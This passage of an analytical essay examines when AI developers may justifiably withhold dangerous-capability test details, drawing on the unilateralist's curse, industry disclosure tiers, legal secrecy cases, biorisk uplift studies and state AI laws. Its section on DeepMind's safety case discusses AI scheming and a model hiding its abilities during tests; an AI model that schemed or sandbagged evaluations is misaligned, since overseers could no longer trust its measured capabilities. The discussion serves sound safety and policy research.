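| 4 | 50% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 20 | 97% |

The average estimate is correct, but the most optimistic holder decides whether the secret is published. Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies, including a vote or a higher threshold for acting alone. If the true values of different secrets are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1, they calculate that each of two holders should publish only if their estimate is above 0.54, and each of four only if it is above 1. With four holders, the higher threshold cuts the chance that someone publishes the harmful secret from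 50% to about 9%. If publication were as beneficial as it is harmful in this example, the threshold would lower the chance of publication only from nearly 100% to about 94%.

The LessWrong post *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* disputes that the unilateralist's curse is a flaw of collective action that affects all agents. People who know about the curse can allow for it, but they need some idea of how many others hold the secret, and real people do not calculate so neatly.

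Another objection comes from history. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede it is not at all clear that following their advice would have improved the past. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most people with access to them presumably thought he should not. They reply that people may remember successful defiance better than failures, and that past societies may have been so conformist that the curse helped to correct them. Neither reply settles whether a tester today is more like Ellsberg or more like the scientist at the conference.

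For AI tests, the curse matters most when several organisations hold the same material, such as a jailbreak that three teams discovered separately. A company that wrote a test and has shown it to nobody has little reason to worry about outsiders' judgement because of the curse. But each reviewer it admits could leak the test. If each had a 1% chance of doing so, the chance of a leak would be about 10% with ten reviewers and about 40% with fifty, which is a good argument for a small audience.

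Bostrom and colleagues point out that the curse also applies, with the same mathematics, when any one person can block something beneficial. Suppose the company's lawyers, its security team, an outside tester and a government agency must all approve a passage in a model report. If publishing it has a true value of +1, and each of the four makes the same kind of honest errors as before, at least one will block it about half the time. A rule that any reviewer may remove a passage therefore produces too much secrecy, even if none of them is biased towards it.

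### The industry's three tiers

The most detailed proposal for sorting information by danger is the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025). The Forum is an industry body, and the tiers reflect the preliminary thinking of its member companies, whose own reports they would shape. The Forum describes the tiers as precautionary, meaning that companies should share information more widely only if they are highly confident that this will not create a hazard.

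| Tier | Who sees the information | What it contains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The public | Research question and scientific domain; high-level methods; full methods and results for public benchmarks; participants' expertise; models tested\*; example tasks\*; how the results were calculated\*; main findings\*; limitations |
| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies, selected researchers and other developers | Fully specified threat models\*; in-depth methods; detailed analysis and interpretation of results\*; details of elicitation\* |
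| 3 | Only those who need it, such as the developer, the evaluator or a national security agency | Specific weaknesses of a model\*; training data; private test sets |

The asterisks mark information whose tier may depend on the results. For example, a developer would normally name the models it tested, but not if that would point attackers to an especially vulnerable one. The developer can share information about a weakness more widely after fixing it, or after a set time such as 12 months.

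The invented report gives a score of 12.5% and a threshold of 20% but withholds the whole test. The Forum does not name every detail of the test, so some of these placements are inferences from its descriptions.

| Detail | Where the Forum's tiers put it | What readers could learn from it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of questions | Public | How much of the result could be luck |
| Number of attempts | Public as part of the calculation, or restricted as elicitation | Whether a persistent user might do better |
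| Tools | Restricted in detail, but possibly public in outline | Whether a real user would have more help |
| Grading method | Public, unless it reveals dangerous abilities | Whether the grader might reject good answers |
| Human baseline | Public | Whether 12.5% is a low score |
| Threshold | Number public, detailed reasoning restricted | Why 20% should indicate danger |
| One example question | Public, with dangerous words removed | What kind of knowledge the test covers |
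| All questions and answers | Private | Whether the questions are sound |
| Exact prompts | Restricted, or private if they defeat safeguards | Whether the testers tried hard enough |

Three facts undermined the invented score: the test had 40 questions, the model got one attempt at each, and it had no tools. None of these facts would help anyone make a weapon. The human baseline could be just as revealing. If experts averaged 10% on the same questions, the model would have beaten them, and the developer would have to explain why it set the threshold at twice the experts' score. The Forum says that disclosing human performance "likely would not exacerbate risks".

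*STREAM (ChemBio)* supports this judgement. It was developed in consultation with biosecurity experts, outside testers and people who knew how major AI companies run these tests, and criteria that anyone flagged as potentially sensitive were adapted or removed. The final criteria include the number of questions and test runs, the grading process, the human scores and an example question, which a developer may censor heavily. In *STREAM*'s sample question, black-out labels replace the pathogen and the procedures, but readers can still see that the answer needed four protocol steps totalling about 600 words and that the question was of roughly average difficulty.

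Disclosing a test's weakness can be hazardous, because attackers learn that the model may be more capable than the developer thinks. The Forum recommends that developers withhold findings that point to an exploitable weakness until they have fixed it. But attackers can try a released model themselves, while the regulators and customers who rely on the developer's conclusion mostly cannot run the test. A developer that realises its test is too weak to publish safely should run a better one before releasing the model.

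Secrecy is much easier to defend for the questions and answers themselves. ISED suggests that evaluators who withhold a dataset explain how they created and checked it, and add a general description or made-up examples. This would let readers partly judge the dataset's quality, but they would still have to trust someone else that the answer key is right.

### The hard middle

The difficult cases are in the Forum's second tier, which covers in-depth methods, detailed analysis and elicitation. This material includes much of what a critic would need, and some of it could help an attacker.

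Elicitation is the clearest example. *STREAM* asks developers to publish how they prompted the model, how many answers they sampled, which tools they provided and how much computing time they allowed. For full credit they must describe this in detail, though they can replace sensitive parts with an outside party's statement that the elicitation was rigorous. The Frontier Model Forum restricts this information to trusted networks, but adds in a footnote that many experts would make it public and that there was not enough consensus to do so. It suggests developers might publish the hours they spent on elicitation, or general principles such as the use of tools.

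Requiring consensus before disclosure gives a minority of cautious experts a veto, which creates the reverse of the unilateralist's curse. The minority may have been right about elicitation, but the rule would have produced the same result if it had been wrong.

The Forum also restricts the detailed interpretation of results, including what they imply about risk. This restriction is harder to justify by danger alone. *STREAM* asks companies to publish which scores would indicate that a model has or lacks a dangerous ability, and to briefly explain why. In its sample answer, a score below 60% would be strong evidence against expert-level skill, because novices average 60% and the questions are easier than real laboratory work. Like most falsification conditions, this threshold would be of little use to an attacker. The Forum does allow companies to share some interpretation at a high level,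 so the two proposals may differ less in practice than their categories suggest.

The Forum restricts information for commercial reasons as well as because of danger. It places in-depth methods in the second tier if they are too sensitive or "proprietary", and cites commercial concerns as one reason for keeping training data private. So when a company withholds something because it belongs to the second tier, that alone is not a claim that it is hazardous.

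The Forum reports that some experts think a developer should disclose more when it claims that a model lacks an ability. If the claim is true, the model has less dangerous information to reveal. Outsiders also have more need to check the claim, because it may lead to weaker safeguards. The below-threshold developer in the invented report, for example, can't easily argue both that the model's answers were too poor to help anyone and that publishing them would be dangerous. It could still withhold the five correct answers, the questions, and any prompts that might work on a stronger model.

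SecureBio shows that an evaluator can keep dangerous material secret and still help readers interpret its results. It withholds hazardous material and protected intellectual property, but publishes which tests it ran, with what settings and tools, and which versions of the model it could use. AI developers can ask it to remove confidential business information but cannot remove unfavourable findings. SecureBio also states whether any redaction materially affects its conclusions. These are its declared principles, and readers have to trust it to follow them.

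### Would more disclosure backfire?

Developers control how much they test, and they may run fewer tests or write less down if any test could become public evidence against them. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), an account of an expert workshop, reports that participants suggested legal protection for companies that disclose risks, since without it companies may have strong reasons to suppress information that others need. Participants also favoured sharing general insights widely and sharing detailed scenarios and parameters only with trusted technical bodies.

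This reply is about liability and would apply equally to a test with no dangerous content. It supports legal protection for honest disclosure more than secrecy. It also does not apply to every detail. A developer that has already published a score and a threshold has little more to fear from publishing the number of questions, unless the number is embarrassing. But a rule requiring full transcripts of every experiment might well discourage exploratory testing, and a private test is better than none if the company acts on the results.

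Another reply is that critics who demand complete evidence may delay necessary precautions. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to neglect some risks, and that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used demands for evidence to delay regulation. AI Frontiers quotes S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who wrote that a "demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay".

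That argument strongly supports someone who warns of danger on the basis of evidence they cannot fully publish, since a false alarm is usually easier to undo than false reassurance. It is a poor defence of a below-threshold claim, which a company uses to justify taking fewer precautions. A company that relies on a weak reassuring test benefits when others lack evidence of harm, much as tobacco companies wanted regulators to wait until that evidence was complete. Casper and colleagues conclude that regulation should first aim to help people identify and study risks, and AI Frontiers proposes that developers document their models' risky behaviour. Both proposals would require more disclosure.

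### Secrecy still allows an audience

The case for secrecy is strongest for full questions and answers, working jailbreaks and detailed attack scenarios, because publishing them could help an attacker immediately and could not be undone. For elicitation methods, the case depends on the level of detail. There is almost no case for withholding the number of questions, attempts and human scores.

Even for the most dangerous material, the argument is a reason to limit access, not to deny it to everyone. The Forum's third tier still allows evaluators and national security agencies to see private test sets when they need them for a decision, and ISED recommends sending jailbreak methods securely to trusted parties who can make models safer. Few people should have access, because each of them could leak the material.

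The public can also learn something about what those people did. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes four levels of disclosure about an outside assessment: nothing, a statement that it took place, a summary of the findings, and a detailed report. Disclosing nothing best protects sensitive information, but the public then can't judge whether the developer dealt with any problems. A summary can convey some of the findings without exposing the test. The developer in the invented report could have had its 40 questions reviewed in private and published the reviewer's conclusion, and the danger of the questions was no reason not to.

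## Secrecy claims that were later checked

Few outsiders can review withheld tests in private, so most of the evidence about whether secrecy claims are justified comes from secrets that later became public. Two of the best-documented cases, a military accident report and a program for analysing DNA, come from outside AI. The relevant facts in each are what someone claimed, what they withheld and why, how others came to check the claim, and what those others found.

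### A military accident report

On 6 October 1948 a US Air Force B-29 bomber caught fire and crashed at Waycross, Georgia, during a flight to test secret electronic equipment. Nine people died, including three civilian engineers, whose widows sued the government for negligence. They asked for the Air Force's accident report and the statements of the three surviving crew members.

The government refused, and its reasons changed as the case went on. Fisher (2007) writes in *The State Secrets Privilege* that the government first relied on hearsay rules and a 1789 law about looking after official records. It raised national security only after the trial judge had ruled for the widows. The Secretary of the Air Force, Thomas Finletter, then filed a formal claim of privilege, writing that the plane had carried confidential equipment on a confidential mission and that "any disclosure of its mission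 or information concerning its operation or performance" would harm the Air Force. The Air Force's top lawyer, Reginald Harmon, swore that releasing the papers would hamper national security, flying safety and the development of secret equipment. He also gave a reason unrelated to secrecy, saying that witnesses would be less frank in future investigations if their statements came out.

The judge, William Kirkpatrick, ordered the government to show him the documents in private so he could judge the claim himself. Another federal judge had done this with a Navy crash report in 1949 and found no military secret in it. This time the government refused, so Kirkpatrick treated its negligence as proved and awarded the widows $225,000. An appeals court agreed. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court reversed the decision 6–3 without looking at the accident report. It saw a "reasonable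 danger" that the report would refer to the secret equipment, and it noted that the widows had not accepted an offer to question the surviving crew. The widows settled for $170,000, and the case became the main authority for the state secrets privilege, which lets the US government keep evidence out of court.

The Air Force later declassified its old accident reports. In February 2000 Judith Loether, who was seven weeks old when the crash killed her father, searched the internet for "B-29" and "accident" and found a hobbyist who sold copies of the reports. In *Statement of Judith Loether*, Loether (2008) told Congress that she was disappointed to find nothing in the report about the project, the mission or the equipment. The report was not stamped "secret". It described how the crew, with engine 1 on fire, had shut down engine 4 by mistake and then cut the fuel to engine 2, leaving the plane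 flying on one of its four engines.

The Air Force had also never fitted a heat shield meant to prevent such fires. Fisher adds that nobody had briefed the civilians on parachutes or emergency exits. The widows' lawyers had asked in writing whether anyone had prescribed changes to the B-29's engines to prevent overheating. The government answered no, and the report showed that this was false.

Fisher argues that the papers contained no military secrets and that the Supreme Court "took the risk of being fooled" by declining to look at them.

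The families went back to court and accused the government of fraud. The Supreme Court rejected their request without explanation in 2003, and they lost again in the lower courts. In *Herring v. United States*, Judge Aldisert (2005) compared reopening a case after final judgment to scaling "a steep cliff-face". The families had to prove that an officer of the court had intentionally deceived the court. Because Finletter and Harmon had made their statements under oath, the families also had to show that no reasonable reading of those statements was true.

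The appeals court found that Finletter's statement could be read as true, depending on what "its" referred to. If the word referred to the plane and not just the equipment, he had claimed secrecy for the B-29's operation and performance, which the report did discuss. The widows' lawyers had read the sentence that way in their brief to the Supreme Court.

The Department of Justice's *Herring v. United States*, a brief opposing the families' last appeal, also points out that the widows could have gone to trial with the crew's testimony but settled for about 75% of the original award. A plot to create a new privilege for military secrets seems unlikely, because the government's brief in *Reynolds* spent only a few pages on such secrets and argued mainly that officials could withhold whatever the public interest required. The trial judge in *Herring* also thought that details of engine faults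 and their remedies could have helped an enemy.

Aldisert noted in a footnote that the report named the squadron running the project and gave the altitude the mission required. He added that, fifty years later, it is nearly impossible to tell which details a Soviet spy would have wanted. Fisher replies that everyone knew bombers drop bombs and that this one had been flying at 20,000 feet. He also points out that Kirkpatrick had asked only to read the report in his chambers, not to publish it. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2006.

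The court in *Herring* decided only that the claim could be read as true, not that the secrecy had been necessary. On that second question, Fisher has the better argument. The footnote relies on the idea that harmless pieces can add up to something dangerous, but it does not explain what these pieces would have added up to. Finletter's claim was also hard to disprove because it was vague and covered the whole plane. The invented model report is hard to disprove for the same reason, since it calls its entire test hazardous.

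### A secret DNA program

Staff at New York City's crime laboratory wrote the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), a program that calculates how likely it is that a suspect's DNA is present in a mixture of several people's DNA. The non-profit newsroom ProPublica reported that the city used FST in about 1,350 criminal cases between 2011 and 2017. The laboratory successfully opposed defence lawyers who asked to examine the source code. Its reason was commercial, since the city owned the code, and it had no dangerous information to protect. The case still illustrates what can go wrong when nobody outside can inspect a test.

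Defence lawyers had tried to get round the secrecy by building their own program to reproduce FST's results. On data from the laboratory's validation study, the two programs often agreed but sometimes did not, and the lawyers could not tell which was wrong.

According to ABA Journal's *Federal judge releases DNA software source code*, Judge Valerie Caproni ruled in July 2016 that the code was relevant, at least to a hearing on whether to admit the laboratory's expert evidence. She was the first judge to make the laboratory hand it over. The defence expert Nathaniel Adams then read the code and found a function, unknown outside the laboratory, that discarded data under certain circumstances. According to *Independent Testing of Software Used in the Criminal Justice System*, the function ran counter to the method the laboratory had described in testimony, in peer-reviewed articles and at conferences.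 *The Right To Confront Your Accusers* (Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues, 2019), which Adams co-wrote, raises the danger of false inclusion, in which software links someone to a sample that does not contain their DNA.

Adams reviewed the code under an order that barred everyone in the case from sharing or discussing it. Confidential review succeeded to the extent that one qualified person, working for the side with a reason to look hard, found the hidden function. But the order also kept the code from everyone else whose case had involved an FST report. Caproni lifted the order in October 2017 after a request from ProPublica, which published the code online, as its article *Federal Judge Unseals New York Crime Lab's Software for Analyzing DNA Evidence* describes. By then the laboratory had stopped using FST.

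The discovery does not show how many of the 1,350 results were misleading, since the function operated only in some circumstances. But it exposes a weakness in publishing a method without the materials, because journal reviewers had read a description of FST that did not match the program. An AI developer could likewise describe its automatic grader in good faith and be wrong about what the grader does.

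### GPT-2

The first famous hazard claim in AI was about a model rather than a test. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The company withheld the full version because it feared people would misuse it, for example to produce convincing fake news. According to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, some AI researchers thought this was a wise precaution and others dismissed it as a publicity stunt.

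OpenAI itself ended the secrecy. In May 2019 it began a "staged release" of increasingly large versions of the model, and six months after the announcement it published a report on the effects of its decision. It released the full model in November. The feared harms never materialised, which The Decoder attributes partly to the alternatives already available by then.

Once the full model was out, OpenAI could not stop anyone from misusing it, so the lack of apparent harm afterward is fairly good evidence that GPT-2 was not very dangerous. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI was wrong to withhold the model in February, when less was known about it and there were fewer alternatives. But if others could build something similar within months, withholding GPT-2 could only have delayed misuse for about that long. The engineer Chip Huyen, then at Nvidia, said at the time that the staged release wasn't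 particularly useful because the work was "very easily replicable", but that it might set a useful precedent.

To its credit, OpenAI kept reconsidering its claim during the staged release, whereas Finletter's claim stood until the Air Force declassified its old files. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Congress in June 2019 that the staged release was a prototype for responsible norms. The industry preferred to test models, add safeguards and release them, so nobody learned how the prototype would have worked with a more dangerous model.

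### Help with biological weapons

In the debate about biological weapons, researchers did not wait for anyone to open the secret evidence. They ran new experiments.

Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2025) reviewed the early studies in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*. In the first, by Soice and colleagues, three groups of three or four students with no scientific training used chatbots to help plan a biological attack. Soice and colleagues concluded that language models would bring pathogens capable of causing a pandemic within reach of many people, including some with little or no laboratory experience. But the experiment had no comparison group using only the internet, so the students might have learned just as much from a search engine.

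Later studies by OpenAI, Anthropic and the research organisation RAND did make this comparison. They were looking for uplift, the extra help a model gives beyond what people can already get.

| Study | Participants | Compared with the internet alone? | Reported result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Soice and colleagues | 9 to 12 students | No | Potential for uplift |
| RAND | 45, with varied expertise | Yes | No statistically significant uplift |
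| OpenAI, testing GPT-4 | 50 people with biology PhDs and 50 undergraduates | Yes | No statistically significant uplift |
| Anthropic, testing Claude 3 | Not stated | Yes | "Minor uplift", statistical significance unclear |

Only one study with a comparison group reported any uplift, and it was the least documented. Anthropic did not state how many people took part in it or what expertise they had, though neither fact would help anyone build a weapon.

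Peppin and colleagues concluded that the evidence then available did not support popular concerns about AI and biological weapons. Several of them work for Cohere or Mistral AI, which build language models and would benefit if people worried less, although others work at universities. A study of 45 or 100 people could also easily miss a moderate benefit, so "no statistically significant uplift" is a weak finding. Both RAND and Soice and colleagues presented their results as exploratory and did not rule out that later models would help more.

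The paper's stronger objection is that all four studies concerned only information and planning. An attacker also has to obtain materials, grow the organism, test it and spread it. By some estimates, only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and access to materials. OpenAI itself wrote that access to information is not enough to create a biological threat. Peppin and colleagues knew of no experiment linking a chatbot's planning help to success in any later step.

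Hong and colleagues (2026) tested part of that connection in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Between June and August 2025, they randomly assigned 153 novices to use language models or to rely on the internet alone. The participants then worked in a real laboratory on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic material. Hong and colleagues registered their plan in advance, and the investigators did not know who was in which group.

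About four people with language models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with about five (6.6%) of those with only the internet. The language-model group did better on four of the five individual tasks, with the largest gap in growing cells (69% succeeded, against 55%). None of these differences was statistically significant. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that language models made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62 times, from a small hindrance to a large benefit.

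So few people finished the sequence that the main comparison could have missed an important effect. If language models had doubled the completion rate, a trial of this size would have detected it only about one time in four. The participants were also novices, so the result may not apply to a trained biologist who needs help with one difficult step. The models date from mid-2025, and SecureBio has since found that newer models outscore experts on its tests of biological knowledge.

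The trial by Hong and colleagues is still the best evidence on novices, and it counts heavily against the prediction of Soice and colleagues, at least for models of that period. It does not contradict the AI companies that added safeguards in 2025, because they usually said only that they could not rule out serious help. A modest benefit that nobody can measure precisely is consistent with that caution. Hong and colleagues also published their design, sample size and success rates without revealing how to make a pathogen. Companies that call an entire uplift study too dangerous to describe should have to explain why they can't do the same.

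### Claude Mythos Preview

Jack Clark had left OpenAI by the end of 2020 and co-founded Anthropic. In April 2026, Anthropic also announced a model that it said was too dangerous for public release, Claude Mythos Preview. It published much more evidence for this claim than OpenAI had for its earlier one.

Anthropic claimed that the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Its examples were a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it, and a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg that an automated testing tool had missed despite running the faulty line five million times. The model also found a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD and wrote a working attack for it without human help.

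Anthropic withheld three things. It gave the model only to selected organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so that they could fix their software before attackers had similar tools. It withheld details of unfixed flaws, but for some of them it published hash commitments, which are digital fingerprints that can later prove what it knew. It also redacted parts of its risk report. The first two decisions had an obvious safety reason, since a description of an unfixed flaw gives attackers most of what they need to exploit it.

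The people who maintain OpenBSD, FFmpeg and FreeBSD could confirm the named flaws, but outsiders had no similar way to check the claim of "thousands". The Decoder also cites experienced programmers who had independently noticed an improvement in AI tools. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux developer, said that the AI-written security reports he received had been obviously poor for months and then abruptly improved. His remarks make Anthropic's claims more believable, but they describe AI tools in general, not Mythos Preview.

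Critics called the announcement marketing and traced nearly all of the model's successes against Firefox to two flaws in a weakened version of the browser. That was a fair objection to the headline success rate, but it matters less for the comparison with Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, because both models presumably faced the same flaws and the same weakened browser. In Anthropic's own tests, Mythos Preview produced working attacks on Firefox 181 times, while Opus 4.6 did so only twice in several hundred attempts. In another of the company's tests, on about a thousand open-source projects, Mythos Preview took full control of ten fully updated programs and Opus 4.6 took control of one.

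The UK government's AI Security Institute had access to the model and described its own tests in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026). One test simulated a 32-step attack on a company's network. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in three of ten attempts, and averaged 22 steps. Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16. The institute cautioned that its simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so it could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

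The institute's results are independent support for Anthropic's claim that the model was a large advance, because Anthropic did not write the tests. They are weaker evidence on whether a public release would have been a disaster, which depends on how quickly defenders could respond. Anthropic's claims could also be both marketing and true, since an accurate warning about a powerful product is good publicity.

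The redactions in the risk report, which Vishwarupe and colleagues pointed out in May 2026, are harder to justify than keeping software flaws secret. Flaws can be disclosed once they are fixed, but there is no similar point at which a redacted argument about risk becomes safe to publish.

Anthropic had said it would try out new safeguards on a less risky Opus model before making Mythos-class models widely available. Later in 2026 it released Claude Fable 5.1 to the public, which is the same model as Mythos 5.1 with stricter safeguards. This suggests that Anthropic meant the restriction to be temporary. When OpenAI eventually published all of GPT-2, people could see what happened without restrictions. The release of Fable 5.1 doesn't provide that kind of check, because Anthropic still reserves the version with looser safeguards for vetted users. The public therefore cannot find out what would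 have happened if everyone had received Mythos Preview in April.

### A safety argument published in full

Google DeepMind, by contrast, published both a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 and the tests used to support it. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This one concluded that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend.

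The argument is that a scheming model would need both stealth as good as that of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation, and that the model's scores on DeepMind's tests show it lacks both. By this reasoning, lacking either one would rule out scheming.

For *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues spent about four person-months looking for weaknesses in the safety case. The six reviewers worked mostly from DeepMind's published paper, with little input from the company, and tried to show that the system was unsafe to use. They borrowed their methods from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

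The reviewers found that DeepMind's case left important terms undefined. DeepMind did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers used their own threshold: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. It also did not specify whether "the model" included tools and long-term memory. The case covered only "internal deployment", which could mean a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, some of whom maintain Search, Android and Chrome.

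The reviewers also disputed the first part of the argument. DeepMind had reasoned that ordinary workplace oversight stops all but the most skilled humans from doing severe harm, so an AI under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth. Barrett and colleagues replied with two accidents that caused severe harm without any stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In August 2012, a bad software change at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

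The CrowdStrike outage is a good counterexample, but Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' own threshold of $1 billion. Both incidents were accidents. They show that one bad change can get past ordinary checks, which is enough to undermine DeepMind's premise, but not how often a model could introduce such a change on purpose.

For the second part, the reviewers asked how much more likely the test results would be if DeepMind's claim were true than if it were false. They thought the numbers too subjective to publish, so they gave verdicts in words. They found "moderate confirmation" that the model lacked top human-level stealth on the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only "weak confirmation" that it lacked the stealth that would matter in real use. They reached the same verdicts on situational awareness. One reason the confirmation was not stronger was that DeepMind had not shown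 that the model was trying its best, and a model capable of scheming might hide its abilities during a test.

Barrett and colleagues found DeepMind's conclusion unsupported, but they did not find that Gemini 2.5 Pro could scheme. They also could not tell whether DeepMind had relied on the paper when it deployed the model or had written it as exploratory research. They judged the paper by the standard for a deployment decision, which would be harsh if it was only research.

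The reviewers could make these criticisms because DeepMind had published enough detail to assess. They praised the company for publishing and said the gaps reflect the state of the field, but worried that their review might discourage other companies from doing the same. A company that published only its conclusion, as in the invented report, would have avoided the four person-months of scrutiny and might have looked better than DeepMind to a casual reader.

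### The secrets that stayed closed

These cases don't show that secrecy claims are usually exaggerated, because we can check a claim only if somebody discloses the withheld material, and the material that people disclose is not a random sample of what is withheld.

Several of the ways secrecy claims get checked tend to select weak claims. Governments declassify documents once they think them harmless, and companies release models when they no longer fear them. Defence lawyers and journalists pursue secrets when they already suspect the secrecy is unjustified. If a hazard claim about a pathogen is true, the information may stay secret permanently, and the people who made the claim get no credit for having been right.

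Selection can also work the other way, because people have more reason to fight to keep a secret hidden if it is embarrassing than if it is only dangerous. They may be glad to show a dangerous secret to a judge or a government scientist. The Air Force lost its case in two courts rather than let Kirkpatrick read the crash report. If Loether had not happened to type two words into a search engine, the families might never have learned what the report said.

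The claims that outsiders manage to check can give a distorted picture of how many are false. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of 100 hazard claims are false. If outsiders eventually check ten of the false claims but only two of the true ones, 83% of the checked claims will be false. If the owners of false claims guard them better, so that outsiders check one false claim and 16 true ones, only 6% of the checked claims will be false.

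These cases therefore cannot be used to estimate the share of silent developers that have a real hazard, which the earlier model leaves unknown. They also differ from the typical model report, because none involves a developer that withheld a dangerous-capability test as hazardous and later let outsiders see it in full. Anthropic's Claude 3 study, whose number of participants is unpublished, comes closest, but it remains closed to outsiders. To estimate how often such claims are true, reviewers would have to examine the withheld material behind a random sample of them, including claims that nobody suspects.

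## Who decides what may be withheld, and by what rules

Critics suspect that some hazard claims are made to hide mistakes, an abuse that US rules on government secrets ban. The Information Security Oversight Office's *Classified National Security Information* (2009) reproduces Executive Order 13526, President Barack Obama's rules for classifying information. Section 1.7 forbids officials to classify information in order to conceal a violation of the law, inefficiency or an administrative error, or to spare a person or agency embarrassment.

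The Code of Federal Regulations' *Classification prohibitions* applies the same bans to nuclear weapons data. It also forbids officials to use classification to withhold information "bearing solely on the physical environment or public or worker health and safety".

### How well the ban works

The ban on concealing errors depends on an official's motive, which is hard to prove. An embarrassing document often also contains something sensitive, which the official can cite as the reason for withholding it. The Air Force's report on the 1948 B-29 crash described a series of mistakes, but it also gave the altitude that a secret mission required.

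Both sets of rules also ban using classification to withhold information that does not need protection. This ban is easier to apply, because a qualified person can often tell from the document itself whether it needs to be secret.

Many secret documents may not need to be secret. In 2006 the Information Security Oversight Office, which monitors classification across the US government, audited records that agencies had removed from the open shelves of the National Archives. An earlier order with the same bans was in force at the time. In a sample of about 1,350 records, the auditors concluded that 24% clearly should not have been secret and another 12% were questionable.

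These records had previously been open to the public, so the figures may not hold for classified documents in general. The audit also did not establish how many of the errors were attempts to hide something, and many may have come from excessive caution. The Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526* describes the Reducing Over-Classification Act, which Congress passed in 2010, evidently because it thought the problem needed more than an executive order.

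Obama's order, *EO 13526* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2010), is meant to counter excessive caution. It requires officials who can classify information to have yearly training that covers over-classification, and they can face sanctions for classifying information improperly as well as for failing to protect it. Officials probably still worry more about leaks, since people notice leaks and rarely notice unnecessary secrets.

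The auditors found the errors because they could read the withheld records. Rules for AI companies should also give someone access to what the companies withhold, but most do not.

### Redactions under state law

Three US states have passed laws on the most powerful AI models, with almost identical rules on redaction. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in a database of AI legislation, sets out the duties of a "large frontier developer", which is a company with annual revenue above $500 million that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. By the time it releases a new model, the company must publish summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. These summaries can go in its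 model report.

The company may make redactions "necessary" to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must then "describe the character and justification of the redaction" in the published version and keep the unredacted information for five years. Readers should therefore learn whether the company withheld information to prevent harm or to protect its commercial interests.

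New York's amended RAISE Act (New York State Senate) has the same redaction rule, as does Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315 (Illinois General Assembly). New York's governor signed the amendment in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Enforcement begins in January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The Illinois law takes effect the same month, but its requirements for safety frameworks and outside audits start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The firm thinks the three laws have in effect created a national standard, because developers will operate their models in all three states.

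Congress could override the state laws, which already let federal rules replace some of their requirements. In California and New York, a developer may follow an approved federal standard instead of the state's rules on reporting safety incidents, but the state's redaction rules still apply. Illinois would let federal rules replace more of its law, but only if those rules also required independent audits.

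The word "necessary" is the strictest part of the redaction rule. Taken seriously, it would stop a developer from citing public safety to redact the number of questions in a test. But the developer decides what is necessary. ZwillGen, a law firm, expects companies' legal teams to work out what to redact, and warns that excessive redaction may make the disclosures less useful. None of the three laws requires a company to routinely send the state the unredacted version, so a regulator would probably need some reason for suspicion before it asked for the missing text.

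The justification can also be vague, since a developer has to give it only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". A sentence such as "We removed details of our biological tests to protect public safety" might be enough, whether the developer had removed ten prompts or a whole study. Five years is also a short time to keep the missing text, given that Judith Loether read the report on her father's crash more than fifty years after the Air Force wrote it.

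A more serious loophole is that the rule covers redactions but not omissions. The laws require summaries of risk assessments without specifying what a summary must contain. An analysis for the California State Assembly noted that SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". A developer that never mentions how many questions an evaluation included has redacted nothing, so it doesn't have to justify the omission. This gives developers a reason to omit details rather than redact them, especially if visible gaps make readers more suspicious, as the experiments with blacked-out documents suggest.

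CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), a record of the bill's versions, shows that an earlier version would have required developers to publish a safety protocol describing their testing procedures "in specific detail". The final law is less strict and requires a framework that describes how the developer "approaches" its thresholds and assessments. New York's wording is slightly stronger, because a framework there must describe "in detail" how the developer handles them.

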